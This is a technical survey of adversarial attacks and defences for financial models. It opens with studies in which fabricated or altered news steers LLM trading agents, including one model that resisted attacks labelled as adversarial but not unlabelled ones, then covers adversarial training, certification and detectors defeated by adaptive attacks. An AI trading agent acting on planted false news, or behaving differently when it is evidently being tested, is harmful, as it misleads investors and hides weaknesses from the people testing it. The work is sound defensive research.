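Newer trading systems use large language models to judge the tone of news or to make trades directly. Models that only judge tone are easy to mislead. *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported a 93.4% success rate for attacks on models such as FinBERT, which classifies the tone of financial text.

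Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, altered headlines in ways that human readers would not notice but that changed the text the model read. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, altering the headlines on a single day reduced annual returns by an average of 3.67 percentage points and by as much as 17.70. A firm could probably prevent much of this by standardising characters and removing hidden text before passing headlines to the model. Rizvani and colleagues notified the owners of trading platforms.

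Fabricated news is harder to deal with, because nothing about the text needs to look unusual. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested it on a simple agent built on GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive model, using 15 US shares. The attacker could only post in public and did not know which model the agent used. False information changed the agent's decision in 62% of runs, compared with 14% for text that tried to give it new instructions. The same false claim had much less effect without the usual signs of a credible report. The agent was therefore responding to how the news was written, and genuine breaking news is written in the same way.

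Using a more capable model gave only partial protection. The five strongest attacks had a success rate of 65% against GPT-4o-mini, 44% against GPT-4o and 45% against GPT-5. The arrangement of agents mattered more. The success rate was 75% against a single agent, but 9% when three analyst agents reported to a fourth that combined their views before a trader acted. When the analysts debated instead, the rate was 74%, because they tended to agree on the false story.

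The results also depended on whether the false item was labelled. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when the researchers marked the item as adversarial, but did so in 46% of runs when it looked like an ordinary headline. A firm that tests its agent only with labelled attacks could wrongly conclude that the agent is immune.

An attack can control a trading agent's decisions, but whether the agent loses money depends on how the market moves. In Wang and Saxena's two-month simulation, agents that repeatedly received false good news ended up $1,309 richer on average than agents left alone, on a starting balance of $10,000, because most of the shares rose. Repeated false bad news cost agents $309.

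Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, measured returns directly over one month, excluding trading fees. An agent that chose its own tools earned 7.81% without news, 11.59% with genuine news and 5.26% when they added false news. An agent that followed fixed steps earned 5.83% with false news and had much smaller swings. These results don't establish that the second agent was more robust, because it had only 27% of its money invested on average and the comparison includes no result for it without the attack.

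Subtler distortions have a smaller effect. In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made small changes to genuine Bitcoin news, which changed 26.67% of an agent's decisions. Their attacker could also alter the agent's instructions, which someone who can only post news could not do. Giving the agent a structured summary of past prices made it more robust.

### Whether cost protects markets

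Markets are plausibly harder to manipulate than loan applications, because orders cost money and move prices, though the extent depends on what the attacker has to do.

| Experiment | Access the attacker needs | Cost counted |
|---|---|---|
| Goldblum and colleagues | Permission to trade | Capital and trading losses, without fees |
| Nehemya and colleagues | Control of a price feed | None |
| Xie and colleagues | A public account and knowledge of the model | None |
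| Yan and colleagues | The agent's news sources | None |
| *AutoRedTrader* | The agent's news and instructions | None |
| Wang and Saxena | A public account | Under $0.01 per post |

The argument is strongest for order books. The attack in Goldblum and colleagues' experiment cost less than $1, but that figure holds only if other traders do not react to the new orders, and it leaves out the risk of prosecution. A real attacker could also be left holding shares that fall in value.

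An attacker can get false news to a victim at little cost, but profiting from it is harder. Wang and Saxena estimate that an attacker would make roughly $10 by trading ahead of one manipulated agent, and less in the shares of large companies. To make $10,000, the attacker would need about 1,000 agents to react to the same post and the capital to trade on it, though someone who only wants to cause damage would need neither.

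All of these experiments used historical data rather than a live market, so the victim's trades had no effect on later prices. This could understate the damage, because many agents buying at once would push up the price they pay, or overstate it, because other traders might recognise the mistake and trade against it. Yuan, Xu and colleagues, in *TraderBench*, score agents on their returns under simulated market manipulation, which is closer to what an investor cares about than a count of changed decisions. Evidence from real systems will probably remain scarce because financial firms' data and systems are often proprietary, as Zeng and colleagues note in their survey.

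False text has moved real markets, but none of these cases tested a particular model. In 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 share index briefly lost an estimated $136 billion in value, and the hackers did not have to place any orders. In another case, people behind a false report about the company Farmland Partners were willing to risk money, betting on a fall in its share price before the report came out, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2025).

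## Training and certifying models against manipulated inputs

A firm that expects manipulated inputs can make its model harder to manipulate through adversarial training, which trains the model on manipulated records as well as clean ones. This works with many kinds of model but doesn't guarantee that the model will resist an attack. Another approach is certification, a proof that no change to an input within stated limits can alter a given decision. The proof doesn't cover changes beyond those limits.

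### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training chooses the parameters θ, such as the coefficients in the running example, that give the lowest average loss on past cases. The loss measures how far a prediction is from the outcome. Adversarial training minimises the loss that remains after the worst allowed change:

minimise over θ: average over cases (x, y) of [ maximum over x′ in A(x) of loss(f(x′; θ), y) ]

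Here x is a record, y its outcome, f the model and A(x) the set of records that an attacker could submit instead of x. A(x) includes x itself, because an attacker can always leave the record unchanged.

The inner step finds the input change that raises the loss most under the current parameters. Suppose applicants can overstate their time in the job by up to 12 months. The model gives a PD of 26.1% to an applicant with a debt-to-income ratio of 0.40 and 2 months in the job, who later defaults. A common loss for a defaulter is −ln(PD), which is 1.34 here. The worst change is to claim 14 months, which lowers the PD to 21.8% and raises the loss to 1.53.

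The outer step adjusts the parameters to reduce this higher loss, for example by cutting the weight on tenure from 0.02 to 0.01 a month. The same lie then lowers the log-odds by 0.12 instead of 0.24. But the model also gives less weight to the tenures of honest applicants, so its performance on clean data may fall. The worst change can differ under the new parameters, so the developer has to repeat both steps many times.

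The inner step takes up most of the computation. If the attack takes 40 gradient steps, each model update needs about 41 gradient calculations instead of one. The search may also miss the worst change, and the model is then trained against a weaker attack than the formula specifies.

Boosted trees need different methods for generating attacks and for training against them. Gradient attacks do not work because the trees' scores change in steps, and a finished tree is harder to adjust slightly than the weights of a neural network. Developers usually search for attacked records instead, then add or refit trees. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) did this for phishing detection, adding attacked records equal to 25% of the training set. XGBoost's robustness score against the same kind of attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755. The same treatment was too aggressive for a random forest, which performed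 worse under moderate attacks as a result.

### Uneven results on loans

In FraudBench, adversarial training clearly helped only on the Lending Club data, where Zeng and colleagues tried it on one small neural network. In *Tabular Bench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tried it on the five networks they had earlier attacked with CAA, their combination of gradient and search attacks. The table shows each network's accuracy, in percent, on Lending Club loans that should be refused.

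| Network | Clean data, standard training | Clean data, adversarial training | Under attack, standard training | Under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 73.9 | 7.9 | 70.3 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 69.5 | 0.0 | 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 65.5 | 2.4 | 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 15.6 | 53.6 | 12.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Training against manipulated inputs made TabTransformer and RLN far more robust but improved VIME only a little. After it, however, TabNet approved every loan it should have refused, and STG, the most robust network under standard training, approved most of them even without an attack. A lender therefore has to test the defence on its own model.

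The percentages leave out good borrowers, so a network that refused everybody would score 100% in every column. TabTransformer's rise on clean data may therefore mean only that it refuses more people.

Adding synthetic loans to the training data helped some networks, but no method of generating them was best for every network. On the Lending Club data, performance on clean inputs was only weakly correlated with robustness under standard training (0.15), but the correlation was 0.76 under adversarial training.

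Protection can also disappear when an attacker makes larger changes than the developer planned for. On a phishing dataset, an adversarially trained TabNet kept 91.8% accuracy when the altered records had to stay within a distance of 0.5 of the originals. When Simonetto and colleagues raised the limit to 5, its accuracy fell to zero.

### Feedzai's method for derived features

Fraud models usually score a payment using both its raw data and derived features, such as the number of payments on the card in the past 24 hours. A fraudster controls the payment but cannot edit this count directly. If a tester changes the count from 5 to 12, the timestamps of several other payments would have to change to make the record possible, and this would change those payments' derived features too.

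Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, solved this problem at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, by attacking the raw payment and then updating the derived features. Some updates are exact. If payments on a card in the past hour total 1,200 and the attack lowers the current payment from 100 to 50, the new total is 1,150. Changes in timing are harder to handle because they alter which payments fall inside each time window. For busy groups, such as all customers of a large shop, the method looks up the average value at the new time. For small groups, such as a single card, separate models estimate the new value. Melo and colleagues dropped the features that these models estimated badly, without a significant loss in performance.

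They limited each attack by its total cost to the fraudster, using costs based on interviews with fraud experts. Faking a location was cheap, for example, and switching to another stolen card was expensive. The training loop had four steps:

1. Train boosted trees on clean payments.
2. Search for the best affordable attack on a sample of the frauds (5% in the final experiments).
3. Continue boosting on data that include the attacked frauds.
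4. Attack the updated model afresh on validation data, and repeat until its performance settles.

The data contained about 34 million online card payments, of which 1.2% were fraudulent. Melo and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve only up to a false positive rate of 1%, the range in which fraud teams usually operate. Moderate attacks reduced the undefended model's performance by about 30%, and very aggressive ones reduced it to the level of random guessing. The defended models largely avoided these losses, but did 4% to 7% worse than the undefended model on clean test data. On validation data from earlier weeks, the chosen settings had lowered performance by only about 1%, so a firm should measure this drop on later payments too.

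Training on small attacks gave the best protection against small attacks, and training on larger ones protected against a wider range. The results come from private data and illustrative costs. The test attacks also used the same kinds of change as the training attacks, so a fraudster who used a different kind might do better.

### A grid of attacks and defences

Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, tested whether training on one attack protects against others. They used nearly 400,000 Lending Club loans and three kinds of model: a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer. They used four attacks:

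- FGSM, which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient
- PGD, which takes 40 smaller steps
- DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the model's decision boundary
- salt-and-pepper noise, which sets random fields to extreme values

The attacks could change only fields that an applicant might influence. The three gradient-based attacks altered income, debt-to-income ratio, credit-card balance and the share of available credit in use. The noise could also change the loan's purpose and the postcode. FGSM and PGD could move each field by up to a tenth of its range.

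Niewzwaag and colleagues trained six versions of each model, one on clean data, one on each of the four attacks, and one on a mixture of attacks. Attacked records made up 20% of the training data for the last five. The researchers tested every version on clean data and on each attack. The table gives the transformer's ROC AUC, with FGSM and PGD in one column because their results were the same to three decimal places.

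| Training data | Clean test | FGSM or PGD | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| PGD | 0.902 | 0.976 | 0.911 | 0.861 |
| DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| Mixture | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

The protection gained by training on FGSM carried over fully to PGD, and vice versa. Against salt-and-pepper noise, both versions did slightly worse than the model trained on clean data. Training on the noise raised ROC AUC from 0.864 to 0.879 but did not help against FGSM or PGD. The other two kinds of model showed the same pattern. Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend training on a mixture of attacks when a lender does not know which one to expect.

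### Why attacked scores exceeded clean scores

The transformer trained on FGSM had a ROC AUC of 0.901 on clean data and 0.980 under attack, so the second figure cannot measure its worst-case performance. An attacker who wants a defaulter to look safer, and who can leave the record alone, will never submit a version that looks riskier. The attack can therefore only lower the ROC AUC or leave it unchanged. Melo and colleagues state that in their own test, the score under attack cannot exceed the clean score.

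Niewzwaag and colleagues attribute the result to the fixed size of the changes. FGSM and PGD shift the mutable fields by a set amount, the model learns to recognise the shift, and attacked defaulters become easier to identify. The share of good borrowers classified correctly was the same on clean and attacked data, which indicates that the tests altered only defaulters' records. The shift was therefore almost a label for default. In practice, some people who exaggerate their income still repay their loans, and a model that has learned this shortcut might refuse them.

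This explanation is plausible, but it requires the attack to stay the same after the model has changed. Niewzwaag and colleagues do not report recomputing the attacks for each defended model, and the logistic regression results imply that they did not. After training on FGSM, the logistic regression caught 71.0% of defaulters on clean data and 86.8% under attack. In a logistic regression, a gradient step towards "will repay" lowers the log-odds of default for every record, so a fresh attack could not have helped the model catch more defaulters. The attack was not simply pointed in the wrong direction, because it reduced the share of defaulters that the undefended model caught from 75.8% to 65.0%.

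The same thing can happen in the running example, where the formula subtracts 0.02 from the log-odds for each month in the job, so an attack adds months. Suppose a tester adds 12 months to many defaulters' records and retrains the model, which then associates long tenure with default and adds 0.01 for each month. The old attack now raises a defaulter's log-odds by 0.12, so the model appears to do better under attack. A new attack would subtract 12 months and lower the log-odds by 0.12. If Niewzwaag and colleagues built their attack against the undefended logistic regression, at least one coefficient must have changed sign in this way.

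The high scores under gradient attack, including the 0.979 for mixed training, are therefore not evidence of robustness to an attacker who adapts. The DeepFool results for the defended models are doubtful for the same reason. The salt-and-pepper results are more reliable because that noise does not depend on the model. The drops in the undefended models' performance are also more reliable. A repeat of the experiment on loans from Prosper, another lending platform, had the same problem. A neural network trained on FGSM examples scored higher under attack (0.811) than on clean data (0.705).

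The clean scores on Lending Club data are also suspiciously high, compared with about 0.70 for the Prosper models and about 0.65 obtained by Shoeibi and colleagues. Simonetto and colleagues warn that many prepared versions of the Lending Club data contain information that reveals the outcome. If the version used here is one of them, even the results for undefended models may not apply to a real lender.

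A better test would attack each defended model separately and keep the original record whenever the attack fails to help the applicant. The model's score under attack could then never exceed its clean score, so a higher score would mean the test contains a mistake.

### A certificate for a single tree

Even a well-designed attack can miss something. A certificate covers every allowed change, including those that no search has tried:

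decision(x′) = decision(x) for every x′ in A(x)

For the formula in the running example, one calculation is enough to certify a decision. The applicant with a ratio of 0.40 and 2 months in the job would need to claim at least 37 months to be approved, so overstating by 34 months or less cannot reverse the refusal.

A decision tree takes slightly more work. The invented tree below splits first on the ratio and then on tenure. The lender again refuses anyone with a PD of 15% or more.

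| Ratio | Months in job | PD | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.35 | Up to 12 | 18% | Refuse |
| Up to 0.35 | More than 12 | 9% | Approve |
| More than 0.35 | Up to 36 | 30% | Refuse |
| More than 0.35 | More than 36 | 14% | Approve |

Each row is a leaf, one of the tree's end points. Suppose an applicant has a ratio of 0.40 and 20 months in the job, and could understate the ratio by up to 0.03 and overstate tenure by up to 12 months. The allowed records, with ratios from 0.37 to 0.40 and tenures from 20 to 32 months, all fall in the third row, so the refusal is certified. If the applicant could overstate tenure by up to 18 months, some allowed records would fall in the fourth row. The certificate would then fail, and the check would return a record that gets approved, such as a ratio of 0.40 and 37 months.

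### Exact verification of many trees

A boosted model adds up the outputs of many trees, so the verifier has to find the worst combination of leaves that a single input can reach. The worst leaves of different trees may conflict, since one may require more than 36 months in the job and another fewer than 24. Ignoring such conflicts is fast and never misses a real attack, but it can raise false alarms. An exact verifier has to account for them, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of trees. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large model. In the experiments in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025), verification time grew exponentially with model size, and checking a test set took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds.

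*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) makes verification easier by restricting the model during training. If two trees split on the same field, the distance between their split points must be more than twice the largest change an attacker can make. If the attacker can change a field by up to 12 months, one tree could split at 12 months and another at 40, but not at 30. No applicant is then within 12 months of both splits, so the verifier can work out the worst change for each tree separately and add up the effects. This makes exact verification fast when each field has its own limit. Verification remains NP-hard when the fields share a total budget, although the method was still quick in practice.

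On images and web spam, the restriction did not reduce accuracy when each field had its own limit, and reduced it by at most three percentage points otherwise. For the hardest spam test, verifying 500 cases took 4 seconds, compared with 2,142 seconds for an existing tool on an ordinary model of the same size. With a limit of 10 seconds per case, the existing tool could show only that the best ordinary model was robust on between 61% and 98% of cases, a range so wide that it is of little use for deciding whether to deploy a model.

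Verifiers can now handle models of realistic size in some settings. *CERBO* (2026) certified XGBoost and LightGBM models of up to 1,000 trees in a median of 7.8 milliseconds per person. Its certificates cover recourse, the advice given to refused applicants on how to get approved, rather than attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) verified tree models that detect network intrusions. Under the larger of two limits on changes to the inputs, XGBoost provably still detected at least 99.3% of attacks. Trees did better than expected, and the certificates do not explain why. The result may not hold for payments, because XGBoost did very badly under one attack in FraudBench.

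These methods check one record at a time. Checking every possible record is much harder, but Naik, Garg and colleagues did it for models of 10 to 100 trees in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026). Their tool divides all possible inputs into regions with the same score. It then estimates, within a stated error, how many regions contain records whose score could change substantially if only chosen fields changed. Earlier tools could find one such record but not count them. The count gives every region equal weight, including regions where no real applicant would fall.

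### Monotonic constraints

A monotonic constraint forces the score to move in only one direction as a field rises. For a lender, a higher debt-to-income ratio must never lower the PD if everything else stays the same:

if x and x′ differ only in field j, and x′ has the higher value, then PD(x) ≤ PD(x′)

For income or tenure, the inequality is reversed. Boosted-tree programs enforce the constraint by rejecting splits that would violate it and limiting the values of the leaves, so it holds for every possible record. A neural network may need a separate proof. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022), a study of credit scoring, stresses that the proof must cover all possible inputs, because a network can satisfy the constraint on every record in the data and violate it elsewhere.

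The constraint stops applicants from gaining by reporting a lower income or more debt, which might otherwise work if the model had learned a strange pattern. It would also have prevented the sign change in the logistic regression. It does not stop an applicant from overstating income, since a higher income is supposed to lower the PD.

Monotonicity also makes certification much easier. If the model is monotonic in every mutable field and each field has its own limit, the most favorable allowed record always gets the lowest PD. The tree in the example is monotonic, so the verifier only has to score a ratio of 0.37 with 32 months in the job. That record's PD is 30%, and no other allowed record gets a lower one. This works equally well with 1,000 trees, provided the most favorable values can occur together in a valid record.

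Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how much monotonicity constraints reduce predictive performance, using three boosted-tree programs on five public datasets. ROC AUC fell by between almost nothing and about 2.9%. The loss reached 2% to 3% on smaller datasets with many constrained fields, but was typically below 0.2% on large ones, so a large lender would lose little performance.

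Other constraints can limit how much an applicant gains from a false claim. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) capped the effect of fields that are cheap to fake. If the example lender capped the total effect of tenure at 0.2 in the log-odds, nobody whose PD based on truthful data was above 17.7% could get a loan by lying about tenure. The method searches for a record that breaks the rule, retrains the model to fix the violation, and repeats until a verifier finds no more violations. A Twitter spam-account detector that satisfied five such rules caught 5.4% fewer spam accounts than an unconstrained XGBoost model, and its false positive rate was 0.1% higher.

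### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the set of changes it allows for. If a lender certifies decisions against false tenures but treats the debt-to-income ratio as fixed, the proof does not cover an applicant who misstates income. In fraud detection, a certificate for limited changes to derived features may not cover a small change to a raw payment that changes several of those features greatly. The proof also applies to only one version of the model and one cutoff, so the lender has to repeat it after retraining.

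A model that approves everybody would pass every check, so a certificate does not establish that a decision is correct. A certified refusal may be undesirable if the allowed changes include real improvements, such as paying off debt.

Certificates for past records also provide little assurance about new applicants, whose records may already be false when the lender receives them. The lender can check each approval as it is made by replacing the mutable fields in the submitted record with the least favorable values that could be true, then scoring the result. Suppose applicants may overstate their job tenure by up to 12 months, and two applicants each claim 24 months. With only 12 months in the job, the applicant with a ratio of 0.10 would have a PD of 10.5%, so the approval stands even if the claim is false. The applicant with a ratio of 0.30 would have a PD of 17.7%, so the lender should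 confirm the tenure with the employer before approving the loan.

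## Detecting adversarial examples

Checking every doubtful claim is expensive, so a lender may want software that picks out the suspicious ones. Detection adds a second decision to the model's own: has someone manipulated this input? A detector gives each record x a suspicion score s(x), and raises an alarm if

s(x) > τ

where τ is a threshold that the lender chooses. The detector can run before the model and look only at the record, or run beside it and also look at how the model reached its output. The detection rate is the share of manipulated records that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest records that do. Lowering the threshold raises both.

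### Fraud, outliers and shift

Fraud detection estimates whether a payment is fraudulent, whereas adversarial-example detection estimates whether someone manipulated the input. A thief who uses a stolen card without disguising anything commits fraud but manipulates no record. In the running example, the applicant with a debt-to-income ratio of 0.32 manipulates a record by reporting 25 months in the job instead of 24, but still has an 85% chance of repaying the loan.

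Outlier detection looks for rare records, but honest applicants can have rare records too. An applicant with no debts and 45 years in the same job is very unusual but an excellent risk, while thousands of honest applicants have a record like the one with the false 25 months. *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (2025) used data on 30,000 real credit-card customers and simulated some of them misreporting their employment status. A standard outlier detector could not tell the false records from the honest ones because the false values were still plausible.

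Shift detection compares whole batches of records. Advertising to recent graduates changes the batch even if every applicant is honest, while 100 manipulated payments among a million hardly change any average. A rumour that 25 months is enough to get a loan is harder to deal with. Each application looks ordinary, but the lender may receive three times as many claims of exactly 25 months as it did a year earlier. The lender can then tell that some applicants are lying, but not which ones.

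### Families of detectors for tables

Validity rules, such as the formula linking the instalment to the loan amount, are the simplest detectors. A rule that genuine records never break causes no false alarms, but it cannot catch an adversarial record that satisfies it. Broad range checks also miss small changes, which is why clipping extreme values failed in FraudBench.

Outlier and density scores measure how far a record is from past ones. An isolation forest splits the data at random and counts the splits needed to separate a record from the rest, since unusual records need fewer. The local outlier factor compares the density of the data around a record with the density around its neighbours.

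An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a record and then rebuilds it, and reconstruction error is the difference between the original record and the rebuilt one. If the network has learned that high incomes usually go with certain occupations, it will rebuild an unusual combination of income and occupation poorly.

Another family of detectors flags inputs on which models disagree. The applicant who claims 25 months has a PD of 14.9% under the original example model and 15.7% under the refitted one. These fall on opposite sides of the cutoff, so the detector flags the application. It also flags the honest applicant with a ratio of 0.30 and 24 months, because models often disagree near the cutoff whether or not the applicant has lied.

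*Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2022) proposes a check for boosted trees and random forests. A record ends in one leaf of each tree, and most combinations of leaves never occur in the training data. For example, eight small trees fitted to 20,600 house records had 385,214 possible combinations. The detector compares a new record with past records that have the same predicted class, finds the one that shares the most leaves with it, and counts the trees in which their leaves differ. A high count suggests that the new record may be adversarial.

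On eight datasets, none of them financial, this check did best overall, while isolation forests and the local outlier factor mostly did poorly. Using the model's uncertainty to detect attacks worked well against the smallest changes that flipped a decision, but often failed against larger ones. On one dataset of speech sounds, the average uncertainty score was 0.68 for the smallest attacks but 0.008 for attacks up to five times the typical size, below the 0.017 for unaltered records. The attacks were not designed to evade detection.

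The last family of detectors uses explanations of the model's predictions. These detectors flag an input if the contributions that SHAP assigns to its features form an unusual pattern, such as an approval that rests almost entirely on how long the applicant has held their job. *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai, 2019) uses this idea to detect altered images.

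### Detection rates on tables

Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, tested an isolation forest, an autoencoder and a SHAP check against seven attacks on tree models. The data covered Twitter users, intensive-care patients and video broadcasts. The researchers compared each record only with unaltered records in the class the model had assigned it to. A lender using this method would compare a suspicious approval with other approvals, because heavy debts may be common among all applicants but unusual among approved ones.

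Two of the attacks, the boundary attack and HopSkipJump, query the model repeatedly and adjust the record based on its outputs. The other five are transfer attacks, which prepare the record on a substitute model and submit it once to the target model. The table shows the share of successful attacks that the isolation forest caught. The forest's false-alarm rate was between 0.07% and 4.99%, depending on the dataset and class.

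| Attack | Twitter users | Patients | Video broadcasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 100% | 95–97% | At most about 25% |
| HopSkipJump | Up to about 50% | 20–30% | Under 25% |
| Transfer, random fields | 14–29% | 50–65% | Near 0% |
| Transfer, important fields | 0–20% | Under 30% | Near 0% |

The autoencoder usually did worse. The boundary attack was the easiest to catch, but both it and HopSkipJump needed many queries. On the first two datasets, the boundary attack averaged about 275 to 3,500 queries per record, and HopSkipJump about 120,000. A lender that limits repeat applications would already stop most of these attacks, so the detector would add little protection. The transfer attacks on important fields needed one query, and misled the model in 20% to 86% of attempts on Twitter users and 16% to 49% on patients. However, the attacker had as much training data as the model's owner,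 and few loan applicants could obtain that much.

The SHAP check raised an alarm if any input's contribution fell outside the range seen in clean training records of the same class. It caught from none to all of the successful attacks, depending on the data, model and attack. It sometimes worked where the isolation forest failed. For example, it caught one such attack on the video data 90% of the time.

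The reported results do not include a false-alarm rate for the SHAP check, and the rate could be high. If a range runs from the lowest to the highest of n past values, the probability that a new value from an honest user falls outside it is at most 2/(n + 1). The smaller Twitter class had about 400 training records with 115 inputs each, so honest users in that class could average almost 0.6 out-of-range contributions each by chance.

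### A SHAP-based defence for peer-to-peer credit

There is less evidence from finance. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) found that attacks prepared on one kind of card-fraud model also worked on others. It described the effect of such attacks on these models as largely unexplored.

*Explaining to defend* (2026) is the closest test to a lender's problem. Straus, Andreev and colleagues used SHAP values to choose between two neural networks for each peer-to-peer loan. Records that look clean go to an ordinary network, and suspicious ones go to a network with adversarial training. Compared with using the adversarially trained network for every loan, this raised ROC AUC on clean data by 0.0541 and was just as robust under attack.

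This design does little harm to honest applicants, because a false alarm only means that a slightly less accurate model scores them. But the gain in ROC AUC does not show the detection or false-alarm rate. The two networks also need to be calibrated to the same scale, or switching between them could move an applicant across the cutoff. An attacker who knows about the switch would try to create records that are sent to the ordinary network, so a lender should test the design against such an attacker before relying on it.

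### The base-rate problem

Suppose a bank handles a million payments, of which 100 are manipulated, and its detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It catches 95 of the 100 and raises false alarms on 9,999 of the 999,900 honest payments. Of the 10,094 alarms, only 0.9% are right. In general,

share of alarms that are right = p × d / [p × d + (1 − p) × a]

where p is the share of records that are manipulated, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate. The table applies the formula to other invented cases, all with a detection rate of 95%.

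| Records checked | Manipulated | False-alarm rate | Right alarms | False alarms | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 payments | 100 | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1,000,000 payments | 100 | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 20,000 large payments | 60 | 1% | 57 | 199 | 22% |
| 10,000 loan applications | 200 | 1% | 190 | 98 | 66% |
| 3,000 research records | 500 | 1% | 475 | 25 | 95% |

In the last row, one record in six is manipulated, as in most of the tests by Devos and colleagues. A detector that performs excellently in such a test could be useless on payments. A false-alarm rate of 1% may be acceptable for loan applications if one in 50 contains a false claim, but for payments the rate must be about a hundred times lower for half the alarms to be correct. Checking only large payments also helps, because it excludes many legitimate payments and keeps the manipulated ones that would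 cost the most.

The detectors in the study by Itzhakev and colleagues would do much worse than the one in the first row. With a detection rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 3%, the bank would catch 30 manipulated payments among about 30,000 alarms.

### Fixed and adaptive tests of detectors

A fixed test uses attacks designed without considering the detector. Suppose the example lender notices that most liars claim just enough to get approved, and so flags every application with a PD between 14% and 15%. The applicant with a ratio of 0.32 who claims 25 months has a PD of 14.9% and is flagged. Claiming 29 months lowers the PD to 13.9%, and the applicant is approved without being flagged. The detector would catch every attack in a test that used the smallest sufficient lie, but it would miss applicants who knew about it and lied a little more.

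Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-evaluated ten detectors from image recognition against three attackers: one who did not know about the detector, one who knew its design but not its trained parameters, and one who knew everything. Six of the ten were much less effective than previously believed even against the first attacker. The third attacker defeated all ten by searching for images that both fooled the classifier and passed the detector.

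Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors of adversarial examples. One caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of it, but none when the attacker knew about it, and the changes to the images had to be only about 10% larger to evade it. The best detector switched off random parts of the network, repeated the prediction 30 times and raised an alarm if the answers varied. It caught 60% of attacks in their first attempt to evade it. That result alone would have made the detector look fairly robust, but a better-designed attack evaded it 98% of the time.

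Even an adaptive test can be too weak to reveal a defence's flaws. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated 13 published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own attack.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends designing the attack after the defence is complete, and redesigning it if the defence changes. It also recommends scoring the defence by the best attack on each input. If three attacks each evade a detector on a different 10% of records, someone who can use all three evades it on 30%, although their average success rate is 10%.

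Carlini and Wagner advise researchers to report at least the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate. A payment firm would also need to know the detection rate at a much lower false-alarm rate.

### Tramèr's argument

Detection looks easier than classification, because the detector only has to notice that something is wrong and does not have to find the right answer. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the advantage is smaller than it looks. Suppose a model with a detector gives the right answer on an honest record, and either gives the right answer or raises an alarm on every altered version within a distance ε. Anyone can then turn it into a classifier that needs no alarm and withstands changes of up to ε/2:

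1. Run the model and detector. If there is no alarm, use the model's answer.
2. If there is an alarm, search all records within ε/2 of the submitted one for a record that raises no alarm, and use the answer for that record.

For example, suppose a lender's detector works for any misstatement of job tenure up to 24 months. An applicant who has been in the job for 10 months claims 20, and the detector raises an alarm. The classifier then searches tenures from 8 to 32 months for one that raises no alarm. The search must succeed, because the true tenure of 10 months is in this range and raises no alarm. If the search finds 30 months instead, that is 20 months from the truth, which is within the detector's limit of 24. Since the record with 30 months raises no alarm, the model's answer for it must be right.

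The proof relies on three premises:

- The distance is the same in both directions, and a direct route is never longer than a detour.
- The detector copes with every change within the limit, including those that a fully informed attacker would choose.
- Computing cost does not matter. For a neural network with hundreds of inputs, the search in the second step could be impossibly slow.

Because of the last premise, the proof does not rule out a practical detector that outperforms every practical classifier. Tramèr uses it mainly as a plausibility check. He examined 14 published image detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One detector's results implied a classifier with 75% accuracy under attack, while the best existing classifier achieved 30% against changes of the same size. Either the detector's developers had unknowingly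 made a breakthrough in robust classification, or they had tested it against attacks that were too weak. Tramèr considers weak attacks more likely, because a shortage of training data seems to limit robust classifiers, and extra computing would not fix that.

Lenders can make the same comparison. Suppose a supplier reports that its detector stops 95% of attacks that misstate tenure by up to 24 months, while the best adversarially trained model withstands only 60% of attacks that misstate it by up to 12 months. The lender should then ask how the supplier chose the attacks it tested.

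### Attackers with few fields and few tries

When an attacker controls only one or two numerical fields, computing time is no longer an obstacle. The search in the tenure example covers 25 values and takes a fraction of a second. The lender could therefore build the classifier in Tramèr's proof, so a detector that withstood 24-month lies would also give the lender a model that withstood 12-month lies.

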